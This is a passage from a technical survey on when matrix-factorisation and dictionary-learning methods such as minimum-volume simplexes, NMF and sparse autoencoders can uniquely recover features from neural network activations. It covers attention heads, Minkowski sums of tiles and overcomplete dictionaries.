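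The special case requires α > 2/r, so with four or more features, any α above one half is enough. However, for every ordered pair of features, the guarantee needs a sample containing only those two. That is at least 380 samples for 20 features and 999,000 for a thousand. Lin and colleagues leave open whether samples that mix three or more features could replace these two-feature samples.

They also tested the general threshold in simulations. They mixed 224-band spectra of real minerals and other materials from the US Geological Survey's library into 1,000 artificial pixels, discarding any share vector longer than a chosen limit, and then used an approximate algorithm to search for the smallest simplex. Over 50 random data sets for each setting, the error in the recovered spectra was zero when the limit was above 1/√(r − 1) and positive otherwise. This closely matches the theorems, but the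 test was favourable because the data had no noise and the shares came from a Dirichlet distribution that places many samples near the faces of the simplex.

### Absence instead of purity

The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) is the more common way to state the requirement on γ. It requires that the hull of the share vectors contain the ball that touches every face of the simplex, and that the hull's boundary meet the ball only at those touching points. For three or more features, Barbarino and colleagues show that the SSC holds exactly when γ > 1/√(r − 1). For two features, the SSC is equivalent to having a pure sample of each.

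The SSC requires some shares to be exactly zero. The ball touches the face opposite soil at an even blend of water and vegetation, where the share of soil is zero. Since shares cannot be negative, any samples that average to this point must contain no soil. These samples must also surround the point within the face, which takes at least r − 1 of them. The same holds for every feature, so each must be absent from at least two samples if there are three features, and from at least 19 if there are 20.

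The SSC is usually easier to satisfy than purity, because a pure sample of one feature requires all the others to be absent at once, while the SSC lets different features be absent from different samples. Sparse activations, in which most features are absent from most inputs, would contain many zeros.

Fu and colleagues tested how many zeros random data need to satisfy the SSC. They generated nonnegative coefficient vectors in batches of 500, set entries to zero at random, and checked approximately whether each batch met the condition. For a given density of zeros, the data abruptly stopped meeting it as the number of features grew. They also cite an earlier finding that such random data almost always satisfy the SSC once each feature has r − 1 zeros.

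If features have small shares where the theory requires zeros, the error in the recovered features is limited. For example, if 20 features each have a share of at least 1% in every sample, a simplex smaller than the true one encloses the data, and each of its corners contains 81% of one feature and 1% of each of the others. An analyst could still recognise the features. This matters for attention weights, which are never exactly zero because they come from a softmax.

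Zeros that depend on one another are more harmful. Suppose a network has separate features for rabbits and fur, and every activation that contains rabbit also contains at least one part fur for every four parts rabbit. If we replace the rabbit corner with a mixture of 80% rabbit and 20% fur, every sample still has nonnegative shares, because the new corner never contributes more fur than the sample contains. The new simplex has 80% of the old volume, so the true simplex is not the smallest. More data of the same kind would not help, even if many samples lacked many of the other features. As with SPA, the remedy is an activation that contains rabbit without fur.

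### Noise

Noise pushes some samples outside the true simplex, so the smallest simplex that encloses them all is too large. Barbarino and colleagues therefore look for the simplex of smallest volume that has every sample within a distance ε of it, where ε is an upper limit on the noise in any sample.

For any positive ε, however small, some data satisfy the SSC but give the looser problem an optimal solution far from the true corners. The hexagon shows how this can happen. At α = 0.67 the SSC holds, but the upside-down triangle is only 2% larger than the true one. A small allowance for noise lets both triangles shrink, and a slight disturbance can then change which is smaller.

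Some margin is needed, and the expanded SSC provides it by requiring γ ≥ 1/p for some p below √(r − 1). At p = 1 this is separability, and as p approaches √(r − 1) it approaches the ordinary SSC. Let σ and ‖A‖ be the smallest and largest singular values of A, and let q = √(r − p²), which falls to one as the margin disappears. Barbarino and colleagues prove that if

ε ≤ C₁ (min{q, √2} − 1)² · σq² / (r^(9/2) p²),

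then each estimated corner lies within

C₂ ‖A‖ · √( ε · r^(7/2) p² / (min{q² − 1, 1} · σq²) )

of its true corner, where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants.

The error bound grows with the square root of the noise, so halving the bound requires cutting the noise to a quarter. The number of features has a stronger effect. If q is at least √2 and σ, ‖A‖ and p/q stay the same, doubling the number of features reduces the permitted noise by a factor of about 23 and multiplies the error bound by about 3.4. Going from ten features to a thousand reduces the permitted noise by a factor of a billion. A small σ also reduces the permitted noise. The paper does not give values for the constants, so one cannot use the theorem to show that the noise in a particular model is low enough.

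The bound improves when the data are nearly separable. If p exceeds one by no more than a constant divided by r, and ε is at most a constant times σ/r^(3/2), the error is at most a constant times

‖A*‖ · ( ε · r^(3/2)/σ + r(p − 1) ),

where A* contains the estimated corners. The first term is proportional to the noise. The second remains even without noise, because this simpler proof treats any lack of purity as an error.

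If pure samples exist, an analyst has little reason to choose the smallest simplex over the best algorithms for that case. In Barbarino and colleagues' comparison, the version of SPA that first rescales the data has an error bound smaller than the minimum-volume bound by a factor of about r^(3/2). Ordinary SPA has a worse guarantee than the minimum-volume method when the corners are close enough to linear dependence. Nobody knows whether the minimum-volume bounds are tight, so the true dependence on r may be milder. Some limit on the noise is unavoidable, because noise as large as σ can make the corners linearly dependent.

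These results limit the noise in every sample, so a single corrupted activation can violate them. In practice, researchers often replace the strict limit with a penalty and minimise

‖X − AS‖² + λ · det(AᵀA),

where X contains the samples and S their shares. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, notes that choosing λ is not trivial. A large λ pulls the corners into the data, and a small one lets noise push them outwards. The answer therefore depends on a setting that the data do not determine.

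### Solving the problem and checking the answer

Finding the smallest enclosing simplex is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Efficient exact algorithms exist for up to four features and for separable data. Barbarino and colleagues say it is an open question whether the expanded SSC makes the problem easier. Existing algorithms improve an initial guess step by step and often do well in experiments, but they can stop at a simplex that is not the smallest, and the theorems do not apply to such a result.

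Checking the spread is also hard. Computing γ is NP-hard even when the shares are known, and so is checking the SSC. Fu and colleagues describe an approximate test, which is to find the vector y that solves

maximise ‖y‖² subject to y·s ≥ 0 for every share vector s, and y₁ + … + yᵣ = 1.

The SSC holds exactly when the maximum is one and only the corners (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on reach it. The six samples at α = 0.6 fail because the vector (−0.5, 0.75, 0.75) satisfies the constraints and gives 1.375, which exceeds one. Barbarino and colleagues offer a quicker partial check. For each feature, a linear program can test whether the hull contains the point where the line from the even blend to that feature's corner leaves the ball. The expanded SSC fails if the hull misses any of these points, but it may or may not hold if the hull contains them all.

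All of these checks need the true shares, but an analyst has only the fitted ones. Suppose the analyst fits the six samples at α = 0.6 with the upside-down triangle. In this triangle's coordinates, the samples again lie in pairs on the edges, now with a dominant share of 75%. That is above 2/3, so the fitted shares satisfy the SSC even though the triangle is wrong. This proves that the upside-down triangle is the unique smallest triangle around the data, so every successful run of the algorithm will return it.

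A check on fitted shares can therefore confirm that the algorithm has found the smallest simplex, but not that this simplex is the true one. To establish that, the analyst needs separate evidence about the hidden shares, such as a known spectrum in remote sensing or inputs designed to activate one feature without another.

### Without the sum-to-one rule

An SAE's reconstructions fill a cone, which no simplex can enclose. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) gives a version of the criterion that works for cones. Write the data as X = AS, where the columns of A are the features and S contains nonnegative coefficients, with one row for each feature and one column for each sample. The method minimises det(AᵀA) while requiring each feature's coefficients, rather than each sample's, to sum to one over the whole data set. This constraint only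 fixes the scale of each feature, so it doesn't restrict which data the model can represent.

If the features are linearly independent and the coefficients, scaled in this way, satisfy the SSC, the solution is unique up to order and scale.

1. Any other exact solution has the form S′ = QS and A′ = AQ⁻¹ for some invertible matrix Q. Because the rows of S and of S′ sum to one, the rows of Q do too.
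2. The coefficients in S′ cannot be negative. Since the samples spread widely, this forces each row of Q to have a length no greater than the sum of its entries, which is one.
3. The absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the rows, so |det Q| ≤ 1.
4. The new objective is det(AᵀA)/(det Q)², which is at least det(AᵀA). The two are equal only if Q merely reorders the features.

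Of the minimum-volume theorems, this one is closest to the SAE setting. It allows features with negative entries and coefficients of any size. But it requires the tip of the cone to be at the origin, so the analyst must know the offset b and subtract it. It also requires the features to be linearly independent, which rules out dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. The guarantee does not transfer to ordinary SAEs, because their training does not minimise this determinant.

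### Factorising nonnegative activations

The rank condition is easiest to meet when an analyst looks for a few concepts in a layer with many neurons, because a few dozen vectors in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions can easily be linearly independent. For example, CRAFT, a 2023 method for explaining image classifiers, uses nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) to express each activation as a nonnegative combination of a small set of nonnegative concept vectors. NMF can be applied to some layers of many image classifiers because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so leaves only nonnegative activations.

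Ordinary NMF minimises only the reconstruction error. Gillis and Rajkó restate a theorem by Huang and colleagues that an exact factorisation is unique if both the coefficients and the concept vectors satisfy the SSC. The condition on the concept vectors adds a requirement that each concept have no effect on at least r − 1 neurons, as well as being absent from at least r − 1 samples. Uniqueness also fails whenever one concept affects every neuron that another affects, because the analyst can then subtract a little of the second concept from the first and adjust the coefficients to compensate. It likewise fails if one concept is present in every sample that contains another.

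Concept vectors with few zeros are an obstacle to identifiability in ordinary NMF. Fu and colleagues point out that the spectra of many materials have no zeros at all, so ordinary NMF cannot identify them. With volume minimisation, the concept vectors need only be linearly independent, although the requirement on the coefficients remains. This is a reason to add a volume term to ordinary NMF when looking for identifiable concepts in ReLU activations.

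Sometimes the data determine one concept but leave the others ambiguous, which Gillis and Rajkó call partial identifiability. They prove that ordinary NMF uniquely determines a concept if some sample contains only that concept and the other r − 1 concept vectors remain linearly independent when restricted to the neurons where that concept is zero.

In one of their examples, three concepts act on five neurons:

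(2, 1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 2, 2).

Each has a pure sample. The first concept is zero on the last two neurons, where the others have the values (2, 1) and (2, 2). These are linearly independent, so every exact factorisation into three concepts includes the first one. Now remove the fifth neuron. On the fourth, the other two concepts both have the value 2 and look the same. A second exact factorisation appears, with concepts

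(1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2).

The first concept is no longer among them because it has split into two others that sum to it. Whether the data could identify it depended on a single neuron, even though a pure sample was present throughout. Gillis and Rajkó also show how to apply such results in sequence, using one identified concept to help establish the next.

An example from topic modeling suggests that identifiability makes a visible difference. Fu and colleagues compared two methods on 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee of identifiability, spread the words about a White House scandal over several of its five topics. AnchorFree, which has such a guarantee under mild conditions, produced five topics that each matched one news story. This is only one comparison, judged by reading lists of words, and the two methods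 also differ in other ways.

For activations, the greatest difficulty is that the rank condition applies to the data as well as to the fit. An analyst can always choose 25 linearly independent concepts, but the theorems assume that the noiseless activations contain exactly 25. If a layer has thousands of features, everything outside the 25 fitted concepts counts as noise, and the guarantees cover only noise that is small compared with σ. Each of the 25 vectors may also blend several features that often occur together. Fel and other CRAFT researchers have since turned to SAEs, including the archetypal SAE, whose large dictionaries have room for many more features but are not linearly independent.

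## Theory: activations that add several mixtures at once

The theorems on pure samples and on the smallest simplex assume that every sample is a single mixture, but a transformer layer adds many mixtures, one from each attention head.

### One attention head

An attention head turns the activation at each position of the input (a word or an image patch) into a value vector. To compute its output at one position, it gives every position j a score xⱼ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

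αⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output Σ αⱼvⱼ lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. Fel and colleagues, in their study of DINOv2, prove that the outputs fill the hull if the scores can take any combination of values. Strictly, softmax reaches only the interior of the hull and approaches its faces as some scores fall without limit. In the version of DINOv2 they studied, each score is the inner product of two vectors with 64 entries, so the scores for its 261 positions have at most 64 degrees of freedom and cannot take every combination. The outputs might still fill the hull, but this proof does not show it.

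The hull need not be a simplex either. The value vectors of that model also have 64 entries, and a 64-dimensional space contains at most 65 affinely independent points, so with 261 positions, many sets of weights produce the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) shows more generally that a head's output does not determine its weights when the positions outnumber the rank of the value vectors. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proves that the output does determine them when the input has no more positions than a value vector has entries. One head therefore gives a simplex with unique shares only on short inputs.

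The layer next multiplies the head's output by a matrix W, and may add a constant b. Because the weights sum to one,

W(Σ αⱼvⱼ) + b = Σ αⱼ(Wvⱼ + b).

The corners move and the weights stay the same. Normalisation differs because it divides each activation by a measure of its own size, so for fixed corners the weights remain nonnegative but no longer sum to one.

### Several heads

The Minkowski sum P ⊕ Q of two sets contains every vector p + q with p in P and q in Q. An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' convex hulls. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) proved this for language models in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, and Fel and colleagues use the same argument for image models.

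Suppose one head averages three colours a₁, a₂, a₃ and another averages three positions b₁, b₂, b₃:

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃ + t₁b₁ + t₂b₂ + t₃b₃,

where the s's sum to one and so do the t's. The same activation is also a single mixture of the nine combinations aᵢ + bⱼ, with weights sᵢtⱼ. If colour and position vary in separate planes, the activations fill a four-dimensional shape with nine corners, but a four-dimensional simplex has only five. The number of corners can multiply with each head. In a related polytope, which describes how attention divides up its inputs, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) counts 6 vertices for one head over six positions and 216 for three.

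Fitting one simplex to such a sum fails even with perfect data. Take two two-ended features, warm to cool and left to right, each running from 0 to 1 along its own axis. The activations fill a unit square, and all four extreme combinations occur. An algorithm that picks three samples as corners leaves out the fourth combination. The minimum-volume criterion does no better, because for every p between 0 and 1 the triangle with corners

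(−p, 0), (2 − p, 0) and (p, 2)

encloses the square and has the smallest possible area, which is 2. At most one corner of any of these triangles is a possible activation.

The summed outputs of attention heads do not always fill the whole Minkowski sum. If two heads always used the same weights, their total would be Σ αⱼ(aⱼ + bⱼ), which is a single mixture. Fel and colleagues show that the outputs fill the sum if each head can produce any weights, but their proof lets the weights vary independently across heads. In a real layer, all the heads at one position compute their scores from the same activation, so many combinations of weights may never occur.

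### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues go on to propose that the activations of a whole layer have this structure. Their Minkowski representation hypothesis divides a large set of fixed points, the archetypes, into m groups that they call tiles. Let aᵢₖ be the k-th archetype in tile i, and Pᵢ the convex hull of that tile. The hypothesis has two parts:

𝒳 = P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Pₘ

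x = Σᵢ∈S Σₖ zᵢₖaᵢₖ, with zᵢₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ zᵢₖ = 1 for every tile i in S.

Here 𝒳 is the set of the layer's activations, and S contains the few tiles active in x. The activation for a patch of rabbit fur might combine a point from an animal tile, one from a position tile and one from a depth tile. The idea draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as convex regions in spaces of qualities such as colour and weight.

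Taken literally, the two parts are consistent only if an inactive tile can contribute zero, which requires its hull to contain the origin. Otherwise the activations form a union of Minkowski sums, one for each choice of active tiles. Fel and colleagues allow for this in their explanation.

Their proof covers the output of attention on a given input. They extend the result to a whole layer only as a working hypothesis, with preliminary support from DINOv2.

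### Changing values, residual connections and MLP layers

A new input gives the head new value vectors, so the corners of its hull change. Fixed archetypes can survive this if they were there before the head acted. Suppose every activation entering the head is a mixture of fixed points c₁, c₂, …, and position j has a share sⱼₖ of cₖ. If M is the matrix that carries an activation to the head's final output, that output is

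Σₖ (Σⱼ αⱼsⱼₖ) Mcₖ.

The new archetypes Mcₖ are also fixed, and each share is an average of the shares at the positions the head reads. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because any bounded set of activations fits inside some fixed polytope, whether or not the polytope's corners mean anything. Averaging also makes recovery harder, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The head's output is therefore never purer than the purest position it reads, and attention cannot widen the spread that the minimum-volume theorems require.

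A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. For one input and one position, this only shifts the sum. Over many inputs, the added activation varies, so it becomes another summand, which contains the contributions of all earlier layers. The version of DINOv2 in the study has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its final activation includes 144 head terms. The added activation also determines the heads' scores, so the summands depend on one another.

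An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to the activation at each position. Balestriero and colleagues describe this function as dividing the space into regions and applying a different affine map in each. A mixture keeps its shares if its components all lie in one region, but not if they lie on different sides of a boundary. For example, suppose a feature runs from −1 to 1 and an MLP adds its absolute value as a second coordinate, which two ReLU units can compute. The ends move to (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the even blend of the two moves to (0, 0). All three points are now corners of the hull, so a search for corners would return the blend along with the two original ends, and the geometry would give no way to identify which one is the blend.

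### One sum, several decompositions

Fel and colleagues argue that knowing the entire set 𝒳 is generally not enough to recover the tiles, even if the hypothesis holds exactly.

The simplest ambiguity is a constant vector t that moves from one tile to another:

(P₁ + t) ⊕ (P₂ − t) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Adding a vector t to every colour archetype and subtracting it from every position archetype changes no activation and no share. The set of activations therefore determines at most the differences between archetypes within a tile. An archetype's length and its angle to other vectors depend on the arbitrary choice of t.

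A regular hexagon has a more serious ambiguity. In *The versal Deformation of an isolated toric Gorenstein Singularity*, Altmann uses a slanted hexagon with whole-number corners, which a linear map turns into the regular one without changing how it decomposes. The slanted hexagon is the sum of three segments from the origin to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It is also the sum of two opposite triangles, one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and the other with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1).

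| Corner of the hexagon | Segments at their far end | Corners of the two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) + (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | first | (1, 0) + (0, 0) |
| (2, 1) | first and third | (1, 0) + (1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | all three | (1, 1) + (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) | second and third | (1, 1) + (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | second | (0, 0) + (0, 1) |

The network can be read as having three features that are each absent or present, or as making two choices, each among three options. Reordering or rescaling the features cannot turn one account into the other. Padrol and Poullot (2025) show in *The graph of implicit edge dependencies for indecomposability and beyond* that these three segments and two triangles are the hexagon's only basic building blocks, up to size and translation. Scaling the triangles by λ and the segments by 1 − λ, then adding all five, gives another exact decomposition for every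 λ between 0 and 1.

Fel and colleagues' proof is less convincing than the hexagon. It uses the support function h(u), the furthest that a set extends in direction u. Support functions add when sets add, so decomposing 𝒳 means splitting its support function into several others. The proof assumes that subtracting a smaller support function always leaves a valid one, which is not always true. The assumption would imply that a triangle also has many decompositions, but a triangle is only a sum of smaller copies of itself. Their worked example is a rectangle with one side split into two shorter parallel segments. This ambiguity is mild because it only counts one feature as two copies of itself.

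### When the decomposition is unique

Castillo, Doolittle and colleagues (2020) prove in *Minkowski summands of cubes* that if a polytope has the same pattern of faces as a product of simplexes, its possible summands form a simplicial cone, meaning a cone with linearly independent edges. *Associahedra for finite type cluster algebras and minimal relations between g-vectors* (2019) explains that the decomposition is unique up to translation when the cone is simplicial. If the colour triangle and the position triangle lie in separate planes, their sum is a product of simplexes, so the set of activations determines both triangles apart from the constant vector. The hexagon is ambiguous because its two triangles lie in the same plane.

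Padrol and Poullot prove uniqueness more generally, for every polytope whose two-dimensional faces are all triangles or parallelograms. In three or more dimensions, a sum of simplexes in general position has this property, because each two-dimensional face is either a triangle from one simplex or a parallelogram formed by an edge from each of two. For example, four two-ended features in three dimensions have a unique decomposition if no three of their directions lie in one plane. A hexagon does not have this property, because its only two-dimensional face is the hexagon itself.

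"Generally non-unique" therefore overstates the ambiguity for features in general position in a space of hundreds of dimensions. The ambiguity remains when features are related in special ways, for example when one feature shifts the activation by the sum of the shifts from two others.

In practice, the larger difficulty is that an analyst never sees the whole set. A corner of the sum appears only when every head is at a corner at once. If each of 12 heads independently put nearly all its weight on one position in a tenth of samples, all 12 would do so together in one sample in a trillion.

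Even when the tiles are known, the shares can be ambiguous. For example, three different pairs of triangle corners each sum to the centre of the hexagon, (1, 1). This ambiguity arises whenever the dimensions of the active tiles add up to more than the dimension of their sum.

### Evidence beyond the set of activations

The non-identifiability result depends only on which activations are possible, not on how often each occurs. If the hexagon comes from three independent features, each present half the time, each corner occurs in one-eighth of samples. The centre occurs in a quarter, because it arises both from the first two features together and from the third alone.

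Two independent choices among triangle corners cannot produce these frequencies. The six hexagon corners are equally common only if each triangle uses its three corners equally often, and then each hexagon corner occurs in one-ninth of samples and the centre in one-third. An analyst who knows that the factors are independent can therefore reject the triangle decomposition. Assuming independence is risky for real data, because certain colours, objects and positions tend to occur together.

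A researcher who runs the network can also record what each head adds, instead of separating the terms afterwards. Fel and colleagues recommend using attention weights and earlier layers in this way. The records split the sum into the terms the network computed, which resolves the ambiguities of the hexagon and the constant vector for those terms. But a head is not necessarily a tile, since several heads may contribute to one concept and one head to several. Within each head, the researcher still has to find fixed archetypes behind value vectors that change with the input.

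The attention weights also need careful interpretation, since on long inputs many sets of weights give the same output. One proposed fix removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that the remaining numbers may no longer form a probability distribution, and proposes a version in which they do.

### Fitting points to a sum of two factors

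Bhalla and colleagues examine what happens when a point dictionary, with one sum-to-one rule for all its atoms, describes a sum of two factors. Let M₁ be the set of colour vectors and M₂ the set of position vectors, and suppose the two sets lie in orthogonal subspaces. Suppose also that every vector in M₂ has length at least δ > 0, and that every atom lies within ε of some joint activation m₁ + m₂. They prove that every atom is then at least δ − ε away from every vector in M₁.

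1. Write the atom as p = m₁ + m₂ + r, where the length of r is at most ε.
2. For any colour m′ in M₁, the difference is p − m′ = (m₁ − m′) + m₂ + r.
3. Project this difference onto V₂. The colour part vanishes, because it lies in V₁, and what remains is m₂ plus the projection of r. Its length is at least δ − ε.
4. Projection never lengthens a vector, so p − m′ is at least as long.

For example, suppose the first three coordinates represent colour and the last three represent position. Let red be (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and left be (0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0), and define the other two colours and positions similarly. The atom for a red patch on the left is (2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0), which is 3 from red. If positions can blend, the shortest position vector has length √3, so without error every atom is at least 1.73 from every colour. The dictionary needs nine atoms for the nine combinations, although the two factors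 have only six archetypes in total. With ten colours and ten positions, it needs 100 atoms instead of 20.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a point dictionary of this kind cannot recover separate factors, and they concentrate on direction dictionaries. The lemma shows that no single atom stands for red, but the distance it uses depends on where the analyst puts the origin. Suppose the analyst subtracts the vector for left from every position and adds it to every colour. The activations stay the same, but the position vector for left is now zero, so δ is zero and the lemma gives no bound. The atom for red on the left then coincides with the new vector for red.

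Bhalla and colleagues also describe the hull of the joint atoms as fundamentally different from the sum of the two factors' hulls. With exact atoms at all the joint corners, the two are the same set, because

conv(M₁ + M₂) = conv(M₁) ⊕ conv(M₂)

holds for any two sets. The point dictionary covers the right region and fails only to give each factor its own coordinates.

An analyst can sometimes restore those coordinates. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight on the atom aᵢ + bⱼ. Then

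x = Σᵢ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ) aᵢ + Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ) bⱼ,

so adding up the weights of all the red atoms gives the share of red. An even mixture of red-left and blue-right is the same activation as an even mixture of red-right and blue-left. The atoms' weights are therefore ambiguous, but both versions are half red and half blue. To find which atoms share a colour, the analyst can look for parallelograms, since red-left minus red-right equals blue-left minus blue-right. This requires atoms for most of the combinations, and their number multiplies with every added factor.

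For future work, Bhalla and colleagues suggest giving each factor its own group of atoms and making the weights sum to one within each group. This solution needs fewer atoms, and six are enough for three colours and three positions. However, the analyst has to find the right number and size of groups, and the theorems for a single simplex do not establish when such a fit is unique.

### Softmax and exact zeros

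Softmax limits recovery even for a single head. Consider the most favourable case, in which the head averages the same r affinely independent value vectors in every sample, and the analyst wants to recover them. Every softmax weight is positive. In a finite sample, each value vector k therefore has a smallest weight ηₖ, which is above zero. All the samples then lie in the smaller simplex where each weight is at least ηₖ, and its volume is

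(1 − η₁ − … − ηᵣ)^(r−1)

times that of the true one. The true simplex is not the smallest, so no finite sample can satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) exactly. Pure samples are impossible too whenever the head gives weight to more than one position.

Language models set some attention weights to exactly zero, because a position cannot attend to later ones. But every position gives some weight to the first, so the first value vector is always in the mixture. Rounding can also produce zeros, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this happens only when scores differ by about 100 or more.

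Approximate recovery is still possible, as with the 20 features that each had a share of at least 1% in every sample. Softmax weights can be far smaller than 1%. A score 10 below the highest produces a weight of roughly 0.00005. If each of 20 value vectors always has at least that weight, and the samples spread widely enough within the smaller simplex, each recovered corner contains 99.9% of one value vector.

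Fel and colleagues bound the distance between a head's output and the value vector with the highest score. The bound grows with the number of positions. If the highest score leads all the others by 10, the distance is at most 0.1% of the diameter of the set of value vectors for 20 positions, and 1.2% for 261. An analyst can treat the small weights on the other value vectors as noise, within the limits of the noise-tolerant theorems.

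Exact zeros are possible if the features are fixed archetypes instead of value vectors. An archetype's share in the head's output is an average over positions, so it is zero when the archetype is absent from every position the head can read. A photograph with no rabbit could therefore give a zero for the rabbit archetype, but if a rabbit appears anywhere in the photograph, the head mixes at least a trace of it into its output at every position. To approach the SSC for archetypes, a researcher needs whole inputs that lack each feature, not just more patches from the same photographs.

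## Theory: more features than dimensions

The simplex theorems allow at most d + 1 corners in d dimensions, or 769 for 768-dimensional activations. Most SAEs have far more atoms than this limit. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional activations. If those atoms were the points of a point dictionary, each activation would give 768 equations for its 4,096 unknown shares, and the sum-to-one rule would add one more. At least 3,327 degrees of freedom would remain whenever all the shares are positive.

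### A square with two diagonals

Four points in a plane already show the problem. Let a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0), c = (1, 1) and d = (0, 1) be the corners of a square. Its centre is the midpoint of a and c, and also of b and d. An even blend of a and c is therefore the same activation as an even blend of b and d. Choosing the code with the fewest atoms doesn't help, because both use two. (A code is the list of coefficients that describes one activation.)

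Pure samples would still determine the four corners, and therefore the dictionary, as they do for a simplex. Many of the codes would not be unique, so for overcomplete dictionaries, whether the dictionary is identifiable and whether the codes are identifiable are separate questions.

Direction dictionaries have the same problem. If we give each corner a third coordinate equal to one and treat the four resulting vectors as directions, then a + c = b + d = (1, 1, 2).

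### Sparse codes

Sparsity can make codes unique if the atoms are different enough. Suppose one activation has two codes, each with at most k active atoms. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k atoms that equals zero. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, the two codes must be identical. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) gives the condition as k < spark(D)/2, where the spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The square's four directions have a spark of 4, so codes with one active atom are unique and codes with two may not be. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, far above the 81 needed to guarantee unique codes with 40 active atoms.

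With noise, the atoms must be independent by some margin. The restricted isometry property provides one by requiring

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below one and every z with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two codes with k active atoms both reconstruct an activation to within ε, they then differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Verifying this property for a particular dictionary is usually infeasible. For 40 active atoms out of 4,096, it would mean checking more than 10^169 sets of 80 atoms. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, and guarantees unique codes if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. However, 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions always have a coherence of at least 0.033, so this test can never guarantee unique codes for more than 15 active atoms.

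These conditions apply to codes for a known dictionary. Activations with the same active atoms lie in the same subspace, and an atom lies where several such subspaces meet, so an analyst can use these intersections to find the dictionary itself. In the three-dimensional version of the square, samples with two active atoms lie on six planes through the origin. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* suggests that four of these planes can be enough to find the dictionary if each atom lies on two of them.

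The square shows that this can fail when the data contain no samples on the other two planes. Suppose only neighbouring corners occur together: a with b, b with c, c with d, and d with a. Let e = (1, 0, 0) and f = (0, 1, 0). Then b = a + e = c − f, and d = a + f = c − e, so the dictionary {a, c, e, f} also rebuilds every sample from two atoms. Samples that combine b with d would rule out this dictionary, but {b, d, e, f} would still work unless other samples combined a with c. Requiring nonnegative coefficients rules out both alternatives, because both need positive and negative coefficients for e and for f.

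### Nearby atoms

With a point dictionary, an analyst can prefer codes that use nearby atoms, by choosing the exact code that minimises

Σ sₖ‖x − aₖ‖².

K-Deep Simplex, a method for learning local dictionaries, uses a penalty of this kind, and *Locality Regularized Reconstruction* (2024) studies the connection between local codes and Delaunay triangulations. A triangulation divides the hull of a set of points into simplexes whose corners are those points. It is a Delaunay triangulation if no point lies inside the sphere through the corners of any simplex (*Delaunay-Triangulation-Based Learning with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization*, 2022).

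The connection has a short proof. Let x lie in a Delaunay simplex whose corners are on a sphere with centre o and radius R. Any exact code satisfies

Σ sₖ‖x − aₖ‖² = Σ sₖ‖aₖ − o‖² − ‖x − o‖² ≥ R² − ‖x − o‖²,

because no atom is closer to o than R. The two sides are equal only if every active atom lies on the sphere. If the simplex's d + 1 corners are the only atoms on it, the best code is unique and consists of the coordinates of x within that simplex.

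All four corners of the square lie on one circle, so locality doesn't determine which corners to blend to represent the square's centre. Moving c to (1.2, 1.2) removes the ambiguity, because the point (0.5, 0.5) then has a locality penalty of 0.50 as a blend of b and d and 0.70 as a blend of a and c.

This approach has two drawbacks for activations. A Delaunay simplex in 768 dimensions has 769 corners, so local codes need not be very sparse. The analyst also imposes the preference for nearby atoms, so if the network had blended a and c, the method would still return b and d.

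### Small dictionaries in the sense of volume

The minimum-volume criterion also has a version for sparse codes with positive and negative coefficients. Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, require the absolute values of each feature's coefficients to sum to one over the data set, and minimise the volume |det D| of the dictionary. Their guarantee requires a set of vectors built from the coefficients to lie inside a cube while its hull contains the ball that touches the cube's faces. In the form given in *BLISS* (2026), this amounts to

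Σᵢ |u·sᵢ| ≥ ‖u‖ for every vector u,

where sᵢ is the code of sample i. Uniqueness also requires that the two sides be equal only along the coordinate axes.

The proof follows the one for cones, with this condition preventing any other exact solution from having a smaller volume.

Suppose two features have equal strength whenever they occur together, and their signs agree as often as they disagree. The condition then holds if less than 58.6% of each feature's total activity comes from samples that contain the other. Above that level, a rotated dictionary has a smaller volume than the true one.

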